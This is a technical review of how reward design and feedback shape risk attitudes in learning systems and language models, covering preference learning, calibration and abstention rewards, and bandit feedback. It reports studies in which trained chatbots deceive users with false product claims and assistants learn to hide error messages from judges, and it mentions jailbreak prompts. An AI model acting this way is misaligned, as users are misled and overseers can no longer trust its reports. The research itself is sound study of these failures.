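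In language-model training, a segment is usually one whole response. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the main fine-tuning method can be derived from either preference model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the effect of treating scores learned from regret-based preferences as ordinary rewards. This mistake is harmless in a one-step choice such as the two gambles, because the decision with the least regret also has the highest expected payoff. A developer could therefore remove the luck from the scores by changing what judges assess, without changing the training formula.

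### Luck as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Its main examples are differences between judges and between labelling instructions. Luck also fits the definition if judges see how a recommendation turned out but the reward model receives only the recommendation.

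They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters greatly to a minority of users and slightly annoys the rest. Most judges prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though including it has the higher average value. As in the skewed gamble, including it brings a large gain in a few cases and a small loss in most.

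Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment that can be read as a test with gambles. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. If a is below 0.8, the alternative is worth a for certain. If a is 0.8 or more, the alternative is equally likely to be worth 2a or nothing, so its average value is still a. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values. The top alternative, worth 1 on average, ranks level with a sure 0.45 in the Borda count, because the count doesn't include how far it beats other alternatives when it is worth 2.

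The Borda count also makes the attitude to a gamble depend on the other responses in the data. Strict judges who see only the symmetric gamble and the sure 0 rate them equal. The table shows the effect of adding a third option, assuming independent results and evenly split ties.

| Third option in the data | Borda count of the sure 0 | Borda count of the symmetric gamble | Borda count of the third option |
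|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed gamble | 70% | 59% | 21% |
| Mirror image | 30% | 41% | 79% |

The reward model ranks the symmetric gamble below the sure 0 in the first case and above it in the second, although neither option has changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average values if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. A comparison between a safe option and a risky one breaks this condition. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. For example, strict judges make the same choices whether the prize is 9 or 900, so their choices can't distinguish the two cases. Fitting a model to numerical ratings avoids this problem because the fitted values converge to the averages.

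Their own proposal, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This doesn't recover the skewed gamble's average. Against a sure 0, a 10% win rate implies μ = −1.28σ, because a normal variable that is usually negative must have a negative mean. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores and so can represent a rare large win, but its fit depends only on which score is higher.

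The method can still reveal that judges' preferences vary for a reason missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons favored the more helpful answer and half favored the more harmless one. They then measured how often each model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A standard reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average score, and for 13.4% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of their range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with either ranking method, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

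This risk aversion is designed, and the risk is disagreement between two sets of instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method would handle recommendations with uncertain results.

Chittepu and colleagues deliberately add caution at a later stage. Their method learns a score for how harmful each response is, called a cost, and compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Earlier methods limited only the average cost. But each response still has a single learned cost. If judges compared outcomes, a response that was usually harmless but occasionally disastrous could get a low cost, and the later stage would have no information about the danger.

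### Why judges may need to see the outcome

Judging a recommendation before its result is known keeps luck out of the judgment, but people predict consequences badly, and the system they're judging can influence their predictions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call a judge's prediction of how things will go the *foresight value*. If training rewards a high foresight value, a system can gain by making people too optimistic.

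They tested this with simulated shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature. The chatbot could see a table of product features, but the shoppers had to ask. Buying nothing was worth 0, buying a product without the required feature was worth −1, and a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on its price. A large language model played the shoppers and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. When it judged the conversations immediately after they ended, training increased the shoppers' satisfaction, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

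In *hindsight simulation*, the shopper first makes a decision, a language model simulates what follows, and the judge then compares the conversations. A false promise about a feature gains the chatbot little, because the simulation shows whether the product has it.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in each way.

| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight simulation |
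|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

This is good evidence against relying on immediate judgments when a system knows more than its users. It is weaker evidence for judging advice by its outcome when the outcome depends on luck. The chatbot could usually look up whether a television had 8K resolution, so a disappointed buyer had usually received bad advice. With the skewed gamble, a loss doesn't show whether the advice was sound, because nine in ten buyers lose even when it was. Hindsight is therefore more useful when more of the variation in results comes from the decision and less from chance.

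The study with people also gave only partial feedback. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing got no further information, so they would not have found out if they had turned down a suitable product.

Judging an action in hindsight also requires seeing enough of what follows it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-off judgments can mislead when consequences are delayed. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured how judgments change as more of the future becomes visible, using 2,849 actions from 167 task attempts. When judges saw an action's immediate result, its position in the ranking of actions changed by an average of 1.95 places. In one attempt, an agent put a mug in a cabinet before heating it, and later took it out to use the microwave. When judges had seen only the immediate results, they gave the premature placement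 0.90 and the necessary step of opening the microwave 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when they saw the mug being heated, and to 0.76 when they saw the whole attempt.

Simulation can also reduce the influence of luck by showing a judge many possible results of the same recommendation. If a judge compares the average of ten simulated results from the skewed gamble with the sure 0, and ties split evenly, the gamble wins 46% of comparisons and the score gap shrinks from −2.2 to −0.17. With a hundred results, the gap is −0.07. The judge still doesn't have to trust the system's promises, but the simulator has to get the odds right. A simulator that never produced the rare win would make the gamble look like a certain loss.

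### Judges who see only part of what happened

Outcome-based judging can also favour risky choices if the system influences which outcomes judges see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees incomplete evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and states preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, using the expected reward under that belief. Unlimited comparisons would determine the best policy if judges saw everything, but when they don't, standard training favours the policy that looks best to them.

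In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A clean log may mean that the assistant skipped a difficult step, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If judges aren't suspicious enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what judges see, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of two things. It makes judges overestimate its performance more than the best policy would (*deceptive inflation*), or it gives up real performance to prevent underestimates (*overjustification*). An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it fills the log with details the user doesn't want, just to prove that it did the work. In another example, the learned policy hides bad luck and gives up some performance to reveal good luck.

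The skewed gamble shows how this can reverse a risk attitude. Suppose the system reports wins but hides losses, and also reports nothing when it takes the sure 0. A judge who sees no report thinks a safe choice and a hidden loss equally likely, and so expects −0.5. The safe choice therefore always looks worth −0.5, while the gamble looks worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = +0.45 on average, which is 0.95 better. A more suspicious judge would favor the gamble by a wider margin, because suspicion lowers the apparent value of the safe choice more than that of the gamble. If the reward model scored recommendations and strict judges compared the reports, the gamble would win 55% of comparisons with ties split evenly, instead of the 10% it would win if losses were reported.

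Lang and colleagues also used simulated judges and two small software tasks to test training that takes the judges' beliefs into account. This training found the best policy in three of four settings and standard training in none, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the setting where it failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so comparisons couldn't show how judges valued the two cases separately. The method also requires the developer to know what judges believe when they see each piece of evidence. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, but this is guaranteed only where full knowledge of the beliefs would be enough to determine those values.

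## Guessing, abstaining and calibration under right-or-wrong rewards

When a program can check answers against a known solution, training doesn't need a judge, so nobody's beliefs about the evidence affect the score. The developer still has to set the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for replying "I don't know".

Abstaining is then the safe action, and answering is a gamble that succeeds if the model is right. Each question has a fixed answer, so a 70% chance of being right means that the model correctly answers about seven in ten of the questions it is equally sure about.

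### Why rewarding only right answers favours guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, earns more on average than "I don't know".

A wrong guess earns the same as abstaining, so even a very risk-averse learner loses nothing by guessing. Guessing here is therefore not an appetite for risk in the sense of the two gambles, where the means are equal. It fits the training objective perfectly, and it lacks attitude calibration only if the designer wanted more caution than the reward specifies.

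In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this perpetuates guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on this test, but it answers almost every question and gets over three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

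Kalai and colleagues show that imitating text also leads a model to invent some facts, even if it imitates accurately and the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage this.

### What a wrong answer has to cost

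Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. If the developer sets L = t/(1 − t), multiplying this average by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average reward for answering at 70% confidence |
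|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 version. A developer can get the same threshold, t, by giving one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t points for an abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

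An answer exactly at the threshold is a gamble with mean 0. At 50% confidence and a penalty of 1, it is the symmetric gamble. At 90% confidence and a penalty of 9, it is the mirror image of the skewed gamble. Anything that distorts a learner's attitude to these gambles will therefore shift the confidence level at which it starts answering. In groups of two, for instance, the normalised advantage of the mirror image averaged +0.8, so GRPO would push a model towards answering even when answering and abstaining have the same expected reward.

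*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for models that rarely answer. If a group of G responses contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions, the answer's normalised advantage is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong. In a group of eight, these values are +2.65 and −2.65, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 100. The effective penalty is therefore always 1, which moves the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. An intended penalty of 4.5 should have set it at 82%.

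### Do models act on a stated penalty?

A developer can also state the penalty in the prompt and let the model work out when to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

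They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no penalty in the prompt, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though the published scores imply that it cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%.

A model could score below zero because it is overconfident, or because it doesn't account for the stated penalty when deciding whether to answer. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the second possibility in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from three datasets and told them how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition, right answers and refusals scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so answering could never score higher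 than refusing. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6–42% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a bet on four boxes, only one of which won, with the same payoffs. The models could choose a box or decline to play. Across 100 rewordings of the prompt, they declined 93–99% of the time. So the models could usually work out that a bet was bad, but often failed to when the bet was on their own answer.

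Splitting the task into three queries helped when errors were heavily penalized. Models first answered, then estimated their confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. With +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 that refusing every question would have earned. With +4 and −1, where a random guess among four options has a positive expected score, the three-query method did slightly worse than not mentioning the stakes (0.304 against 0.346), because models still refused some questions.

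Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved with separate queries but still scored below 0 when the penalty for an error was 8. The models Wu and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their refusal rates may not describe current systems, though the later SimpleQA results suggest that the problem persisted in later models.

### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can always answer and state a confidence q. A *scoring rule* turns that confidence and the realised outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if, on average, no other report scores better than the true probability. A common one is the *Brier score*, (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

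p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting q = p.

The training system never observes p, the true chance that an answer is right. It sees only whether the answer was right, and when it was, an exaggerated confidence gets a smaller penalty than an honest one. Suppose p is 70%. If the answer is right, the squared-error penalty is 0.0001 for a stated confidence of 0.99 and 0.09 for an honest 0.70. If the answer is wrong, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.49. One outcome per answer is still enough to favor honesty, because over many such questions right and wrong answers occur in their true proportions, and the average penalty is 0.294 for exaggeration and 0.21 for honesty.

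A low stated confidence also doesn't lead to a hot stove effect, because the model still gives an answer and training still scores it.

All this assumes that the update preserves the average. GRPO breaks this assumption when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which made Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting models overconfident even under a proper scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness:

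reward = a − (q − a)².

When the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. With the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

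The logarithmic rule is proper but lacks this property, because its penalty, −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require the rule to be bounded.

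They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. The table compares training on correctness alone with training on the combined reward. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

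| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training on HotpotQA, the model's results were about what it would get by stating complete certainty every time. It was wrong on 37% of questions, its calibration error was 0.37, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was lower than before training mostly because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

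The combined reward fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy, but better prompting did not. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the combined reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10. A recent variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward but also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

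### Training models to abstain

Other developers give abstention its own reward. The TruthRL method assigns +1 to a right answer, −1 to a wrong one and 0 to an abstention. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 0.5. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also tests TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which by the same calculation move the threshold to 0.25 and 0.75. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abandon a problem partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, which controls how often it gives up.

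A model that never abstains during training can't learn from these rewards. One set-up in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore first trains the model on medical questions in which "I don't know" replaces a random 30% of the correct answers.

Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which, early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. The abstentions have the highest reward in those groups, so the model abstains more. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

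Che and colleagues show that a model can fall into this trap even without bad luck. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −3 and abstaining 0, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of +0.6 on the first kind and −1.8 on the second. The best policy answers only the first kind and earns an average of 0.3 per question. But answering everything loses an average of 0.6 per question, so a model that doesn't yet distinguish the two kinds well enough learns to answer both less often.

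Each update contains the factor π(1 − π), where π is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the signal that could teach it to resume answering the first kind of question becomes 25 times weaker. The penalty for drifting from the original model should pull the model back, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.6 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

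The collapse happens only when questions share parameters. A model with a separate parameter for each question would settle close to the right threshold. The full proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model. In experiments, though, the penalty took no more than ten training steps to stop models from answering questions they could still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters eventually began answering again, but that was a single run.

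The proposed remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and its reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule. In deployment, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is too low. This method increased the share of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration.

### New stakes, new tasks and withheld answers

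A model trained to abstain under one fixed penalty learns a single confidence threshold for answering. If that threshold is 0.5, users can't tell from an answer alone whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%, and a user with more at stake needs to know. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this objection to fixed penalties and trains a model to follow whatever confidence target is stated in the prompt.

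*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tests whether such a model has learned from the reward or is merely responding to the wording of the prompt. In one set of control training runs, the threshold stated in the prompt varies, but the reward always uses 0.75.

A model with calibrated confidence q can decide whether to answer under any penalty L, because the expected reward of an answer is q − (1 − q)L. Calibrating confidence therefore also calibrates value, and whoever sets the threshold chooses the risk attitude. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the Brier reward already provides this flexibility. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, which is the earlier penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t, and the model answers whenever q exceeds t. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, the reward is q − q²/2 for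 a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these rewards gives exactly Damani and colleagues' combined reward. Training with that reward therefore prepares a model for all thresholds at once, with equal weight on each.

Calibration carries over only partly to new tasks. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets was about half that of the untrained model, but seven times the error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Overconfidence matters more when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on a new task but is right 69% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1. With a penalty of 1, its answers earn 0.38 on average. With a penalty of 9, they lose 2.1 on average, though they would break even if the model were right 90% of the time.

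Deployment can expose this kind of overconfidence, because users sometimes discover that an answer was wrong. It can't expose underconfidence that leads a system to reply "I don't know", because nobody finds out whether the answer it withheld was right. Suppose a system withholds 400 answers because it is 60% confident in each. Its record of answers and complaints would look the same whether 240 of the withheld answers were correct, as its confidence implies, or 380 were.

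## What feedback on unchosen actions repairs in an algorithm

If someone checked the 400 withheld answers, the developer would know whether 240 or 380 were right. For a learner that drops an action after bad luck, this kind of complete feedback also changes which action it comes to prefer.

### The greedy learner, shown both outcomes

With partial feedback, the greedy learner quits the symmetric gamble for good once the gamble's running total falls below zero, because it then stops seeing the gamble's payoffs. Only 2.5% of greedy learners are still willing to gamble after 1,000 pulls. Haupt and Narayanan analyse only learners with partial feedback, but their random walk also applies to a learner that sees the gamble's payoff in every round, including rounds in which it takes the sure 0. The total then moves by 1 every round even when it is below zero, so it is equally likely to be above or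 below zero, and the learner gambles half the time.

The even split holds across many learners, but a single learner can still look strongly biased because a fair random walk often stays on one side of zero for a long time. In about 41% of long runs, one of the two options leads for at least 90% of the rounds.

The skewed gamble takes longer to reach an even split. After one round, it leads for only 10% of learners, because the other 90% have just seen a loss. It leads for 41% after five rounds, 46% after ten, 48% after 100 and 49% after 1,000, with ties split evenly. Complete feedback helps because outcomes accumulate until rare wins appear in roughly their true proportion.

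With three options, even a learner that sees and remembers every outcome may not be risk-neutral. Suppose the learner can also choose a second symmetric gamble. If the two gambles are independent, the sure 0 has the highest total only when both gambles' totals are negative, which is a quarter of the time. If one gamble always wins when the other loses, the sure 0 almost never leads. If they always win and lose together, it leads half the time and each gamble gets a quarter. The learner is therefore risk-seeking in the first two cases and risk-averse in the third. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) describes a similar pattern, in which people who rely on past experience avoid risky options more when those options do well and badly together.

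### What regret rates leave out

Theorists usually express the benefit of complete feedback as a reduction in regret, measured here as a total over T rounds. The *minimax* rate is the regret of the best algorithm on the hardest problem. For K actions with losses between 0 and 1, Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give these rates:

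- √(T ln K) with complete feedback;
- √(KT) with partial feedback.

With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 215 for a learner that sees every action's outcome and 1,000 for one that sees only the chosen action's outcome, ignoring constants. With two actions, the bounds are 83 and 141. The difference grows with the number of actions because a learner with partial feedback still gets only one observation per round, as *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023) points out.

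Eldowa and colleagues also cover cases in between, where choosing one action reveals the outcomes of some others. If the 100 actions fall into ten groups and each choice reveals the outcomes of its whole group, the paper's upper bound is about 575, again ignoring constants.

The difference is larger when each action has a fixed payoff distribution and one action is clearly best. With partial feedback, regret keeps growing with the logarithm of T, because the learner has to keep choosing the other actions to check them. With complete feedback, it sees their payoffs without choosing them. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) shows that, with complete feedback, the regret of Hedge, an algorithm that favours actions with high past payoffs, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

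None of these rates can be used to infer a risk attitude, since expected regret doesn't depend on how a learner chooses between options with equal means. When the means differ, an algorithm can have low average regret and still have a few very bad runs. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that, for algorithms with partial feedback whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible, the chance of a regret above x is roughly 1/x for large values of x, up to a fixed fraction of T. The most likely cause is that the best action does badly at the start and the algorithm then rarely tries it, much as in the hot stove effect. Extra exploration makes such runs rarer. If a UCB algorithm explores one and a half times as much, the chance falls to about 1/x^1.5 or less. For a regret of 1,000, the chance falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 32,000, ignoring constants.

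With complete feedback, a learner can recover from early bad outcomes because it keeps seeing the results of the action it has stopped choosing. In the earlier example, the choice is between a sure 0 and a risky payoff between −1 and 1.2 that averages 0.1. A greedy learner that sees every outcome prefers the risky option in about 94% of runs after 100 rounds and in virtually all runs after 1,000. With partial feedback, ε-greedy was still choosing the sure 0 more than half the time after 1,000 rounds.

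Complete feedback helps less when the designer wants caution. *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) studies a learner that tries to minimise variance minus ρ times the mean in each round. It proves that the learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whether the learner sees the outcome of every action or only the one it chose. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) cites another result of this kind for complete feedback.

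The cause is variation in the learner's own choices. Let ρ be 1, and compare a sure 0 with an option that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The second option has mean 1 and variance 1, so both score 0 and are equally good. A learner that is equally likely to choose either has a mean payoff of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, which gives a score of 0.25, worse than either option on its own. It could avoid this by always choosing the same option, but it would then choose wrongly in problems where the other option is better. If two options score almost the same, even complete feedback may not show which is better in the time available, so the choice still depends on luck. (This extra cost doesn't arise with the sure 0 and the two gambles, because their means are equal.)

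### Causes that complete feedback leaves in place

Complete feedback changes which outcomes the learner sees, so it doesn't correct distortions in how the learner uses them.

| Cause of the risk attitude | Effect of complete feedback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Removes it | Bad luck no longer reduces the number of outcomes seen |
| Unequal learning rates | Leaves it | Good and bad surprises still get different weights |
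| Maximisation bias | Reduces it | Each estimate uses more outcomes and so has smaller errors |
| Discarded size of outcomes | Leaves it | A win of 9 still counts the same as a win of 1 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | Leaves the incentive to guess | A wrong guess still costs no more than abstaining |
| Choices based on small samples | Leaves it | The learner still overlooks most of what it has seen |

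Complete feedback reduces maximisation bias by giving the learner more outcomes per action. Suppose ten actions each have an expected payoff of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a learner with partial feedback spreads 100 rounds evenly, it sees ten outcomes per action, and its highest estimate averages about 0.49. With complete feedback, it sees 100 outcomes per action, and its highest estimate averages about 0.15.

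With right-or-wrong rewards, complete feedback could partly help a model that has learned to abstain too often. It would include the reward an answer would have earned, even when every response in the group was an abstention. But with an ordinary policy-gradient update, this signal would still be very weak for a model that almost never answers.

The last row of the table can be worked through with the skewed gamble. Suppose a learner has seen thousands of outcomes for both options. Before each choice, it recalls five past rounds at random and takes the option with the higher average in those five. (Erev and Marx describe a model of people's choices that samples in this way.) The chance that none of the five rounds contains the +9 is

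0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If all five sampled outcomes are losses, the gamble averages −1 and the learner takes the sure 0. If at least one is a win, the gamble averages at least (9 − 4)/5 = +1 and the learner gambles. It therefore chooses the safe option 59% of the time, however many outcomes are in its memory. If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, the learner misses the rare loss equally often and gambles 59% of the time.

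A slightly larger sample doesn't always bring the learner closer to neutrality. With nine recalled rounds, one win outweighs eight losses, so the learner takes the skewed gamble 61% of the time. With eleven, one win does not outweigh ten losses, and the rate falls to 30%. With 100 rounds, it is 48%.

The samples are unbiased. The gamble averages −1 in 59% of them and about +1.44 in the rest, or 0 overall. A learner that used each sample to slightly adjust a lasting estimate would therefore value the gamble correctly. The problem arises because this learner makes a fresh choice from each sample, and the choice depends only on which average is higher.

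If a risk attitude persists under complete feedback, the three gambles can help identify the cause. A learner with a higher learning rate for bad surprises undervalues all three. A learner that ignores the size of outcomes and one that recalls only five rounds both avoid the skewed gamble, accept its mirror image and are indifferent to the symmetric one. Raising the prize from 9 to 900 wouldn't distinguish these two learners, because five rounds without a win look the same whatever the prize.

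### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Complete feedback is usually unavailable outside settings such as share trading. Developers can estimate the missing outcomes, but each method introduces its own errors. Inverse-propensity weighting, for example, corrects the average but makes rare observations count heavily. Eldowa and colleagues weight each outcome by one over the probability of *seeing* it, so the weights shrink as each choice reveals more outcomes, and with complete feedback they all equal 1.

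Sampling several responses to the same prompt only partly solves the problem of missing feedback, because the model itself produces all of them. If it gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, a developer would need 69 responses for an even chance of seeing one. As the model becomes less likely to give that answer, evidence about it also becomes rarer.

**Resets and simulators.** A developer may be able to return a system to an earlier situation and try a different action, or run the action in a simulator. In the ideal version, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls a generative model, the learner can request an outcome for any action in any situation. It can then sample each action equally often, so early bad luck doesn't affect how much it learns about each one.

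Each of these outcomes comes from a separate try with its own luck, whereas complete feedback shows what the other action would have yielded in the same round. Suppose two shares rise or fall together by about 1, but one always does better by 0.1. Someone who sees both on the same day can identify the better one immediately, while seeing them only on separate, unrelated days would require about 800 observations of each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

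The simulator can also have the wrong odds, as in hindsight simulation. If it gives the skewed gamble's win a probability of 8% instead of 10%, the gamble seems worth −0.2, and simulating more outcomes makes that estimate more precise without correcting it. The same two-percentage-point error changes the symmetric gamble's estimated value by only 0.04. Errors in the odds therefore matter most when an action has rare, large outcomes.

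A perfect simulator may also save less data than expected. Chi and colleagues report that the best exploration methods, which use optimistic value estimates for rarely tried actions, need about as many samples in the worst case as a learner with a simulator, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A reward model can score untried responses, but only by extrapolating. Suppose ten untried responses are all worth 0, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score then averages about 0.77, and training pushes the language model towards that response. Scoring the response again doesn't help, because the reward model repeats its error.

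If a reward model overestimates the value of a response, real outcomes would correct the error. But when the reward model is fixed, the language model keeps learning to produce the overestimated response, so it can come to favour responses whose value is poorly known.

### Learning from logged data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a learner has only a log of past actions and their results, such as medical records or driving data. It can't try actions itself to get more evidence, even if some appear in the log only a few times.

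Optimistic estimates are dangerous when a learner has only a fixed log to learn from. Suppose the log contains 100 gambles, each tried once, that pay +1 or −1 with equal probability. About half of them will show an average of +1, and a learner that takes the action with the highest average will pick one of these. It will never find out from the log that the gamble's expected value is zero.

Chi and colleagues describe the usual remedy, called *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly. Their algorithm values an action in a given situation at

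r + γV̄ − b, or 0 if that is negative.

Here r is the immediate reward, V̄ is the average estimated value of the situations that followed the action in the log, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The penalty b is roughly proportional to

√(variance of the next situation's value / number of times the action appears).

An action might appear to have no variance after two similar results, so the algorithm also sets a minimum penalty that depends only on the number of tries. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the 0 that the algorithm assigns to an untried action is the lowest possible value. Optimistic algorithms add the same kind of term instead of subtracting it, because they can test whether their optimism was right.

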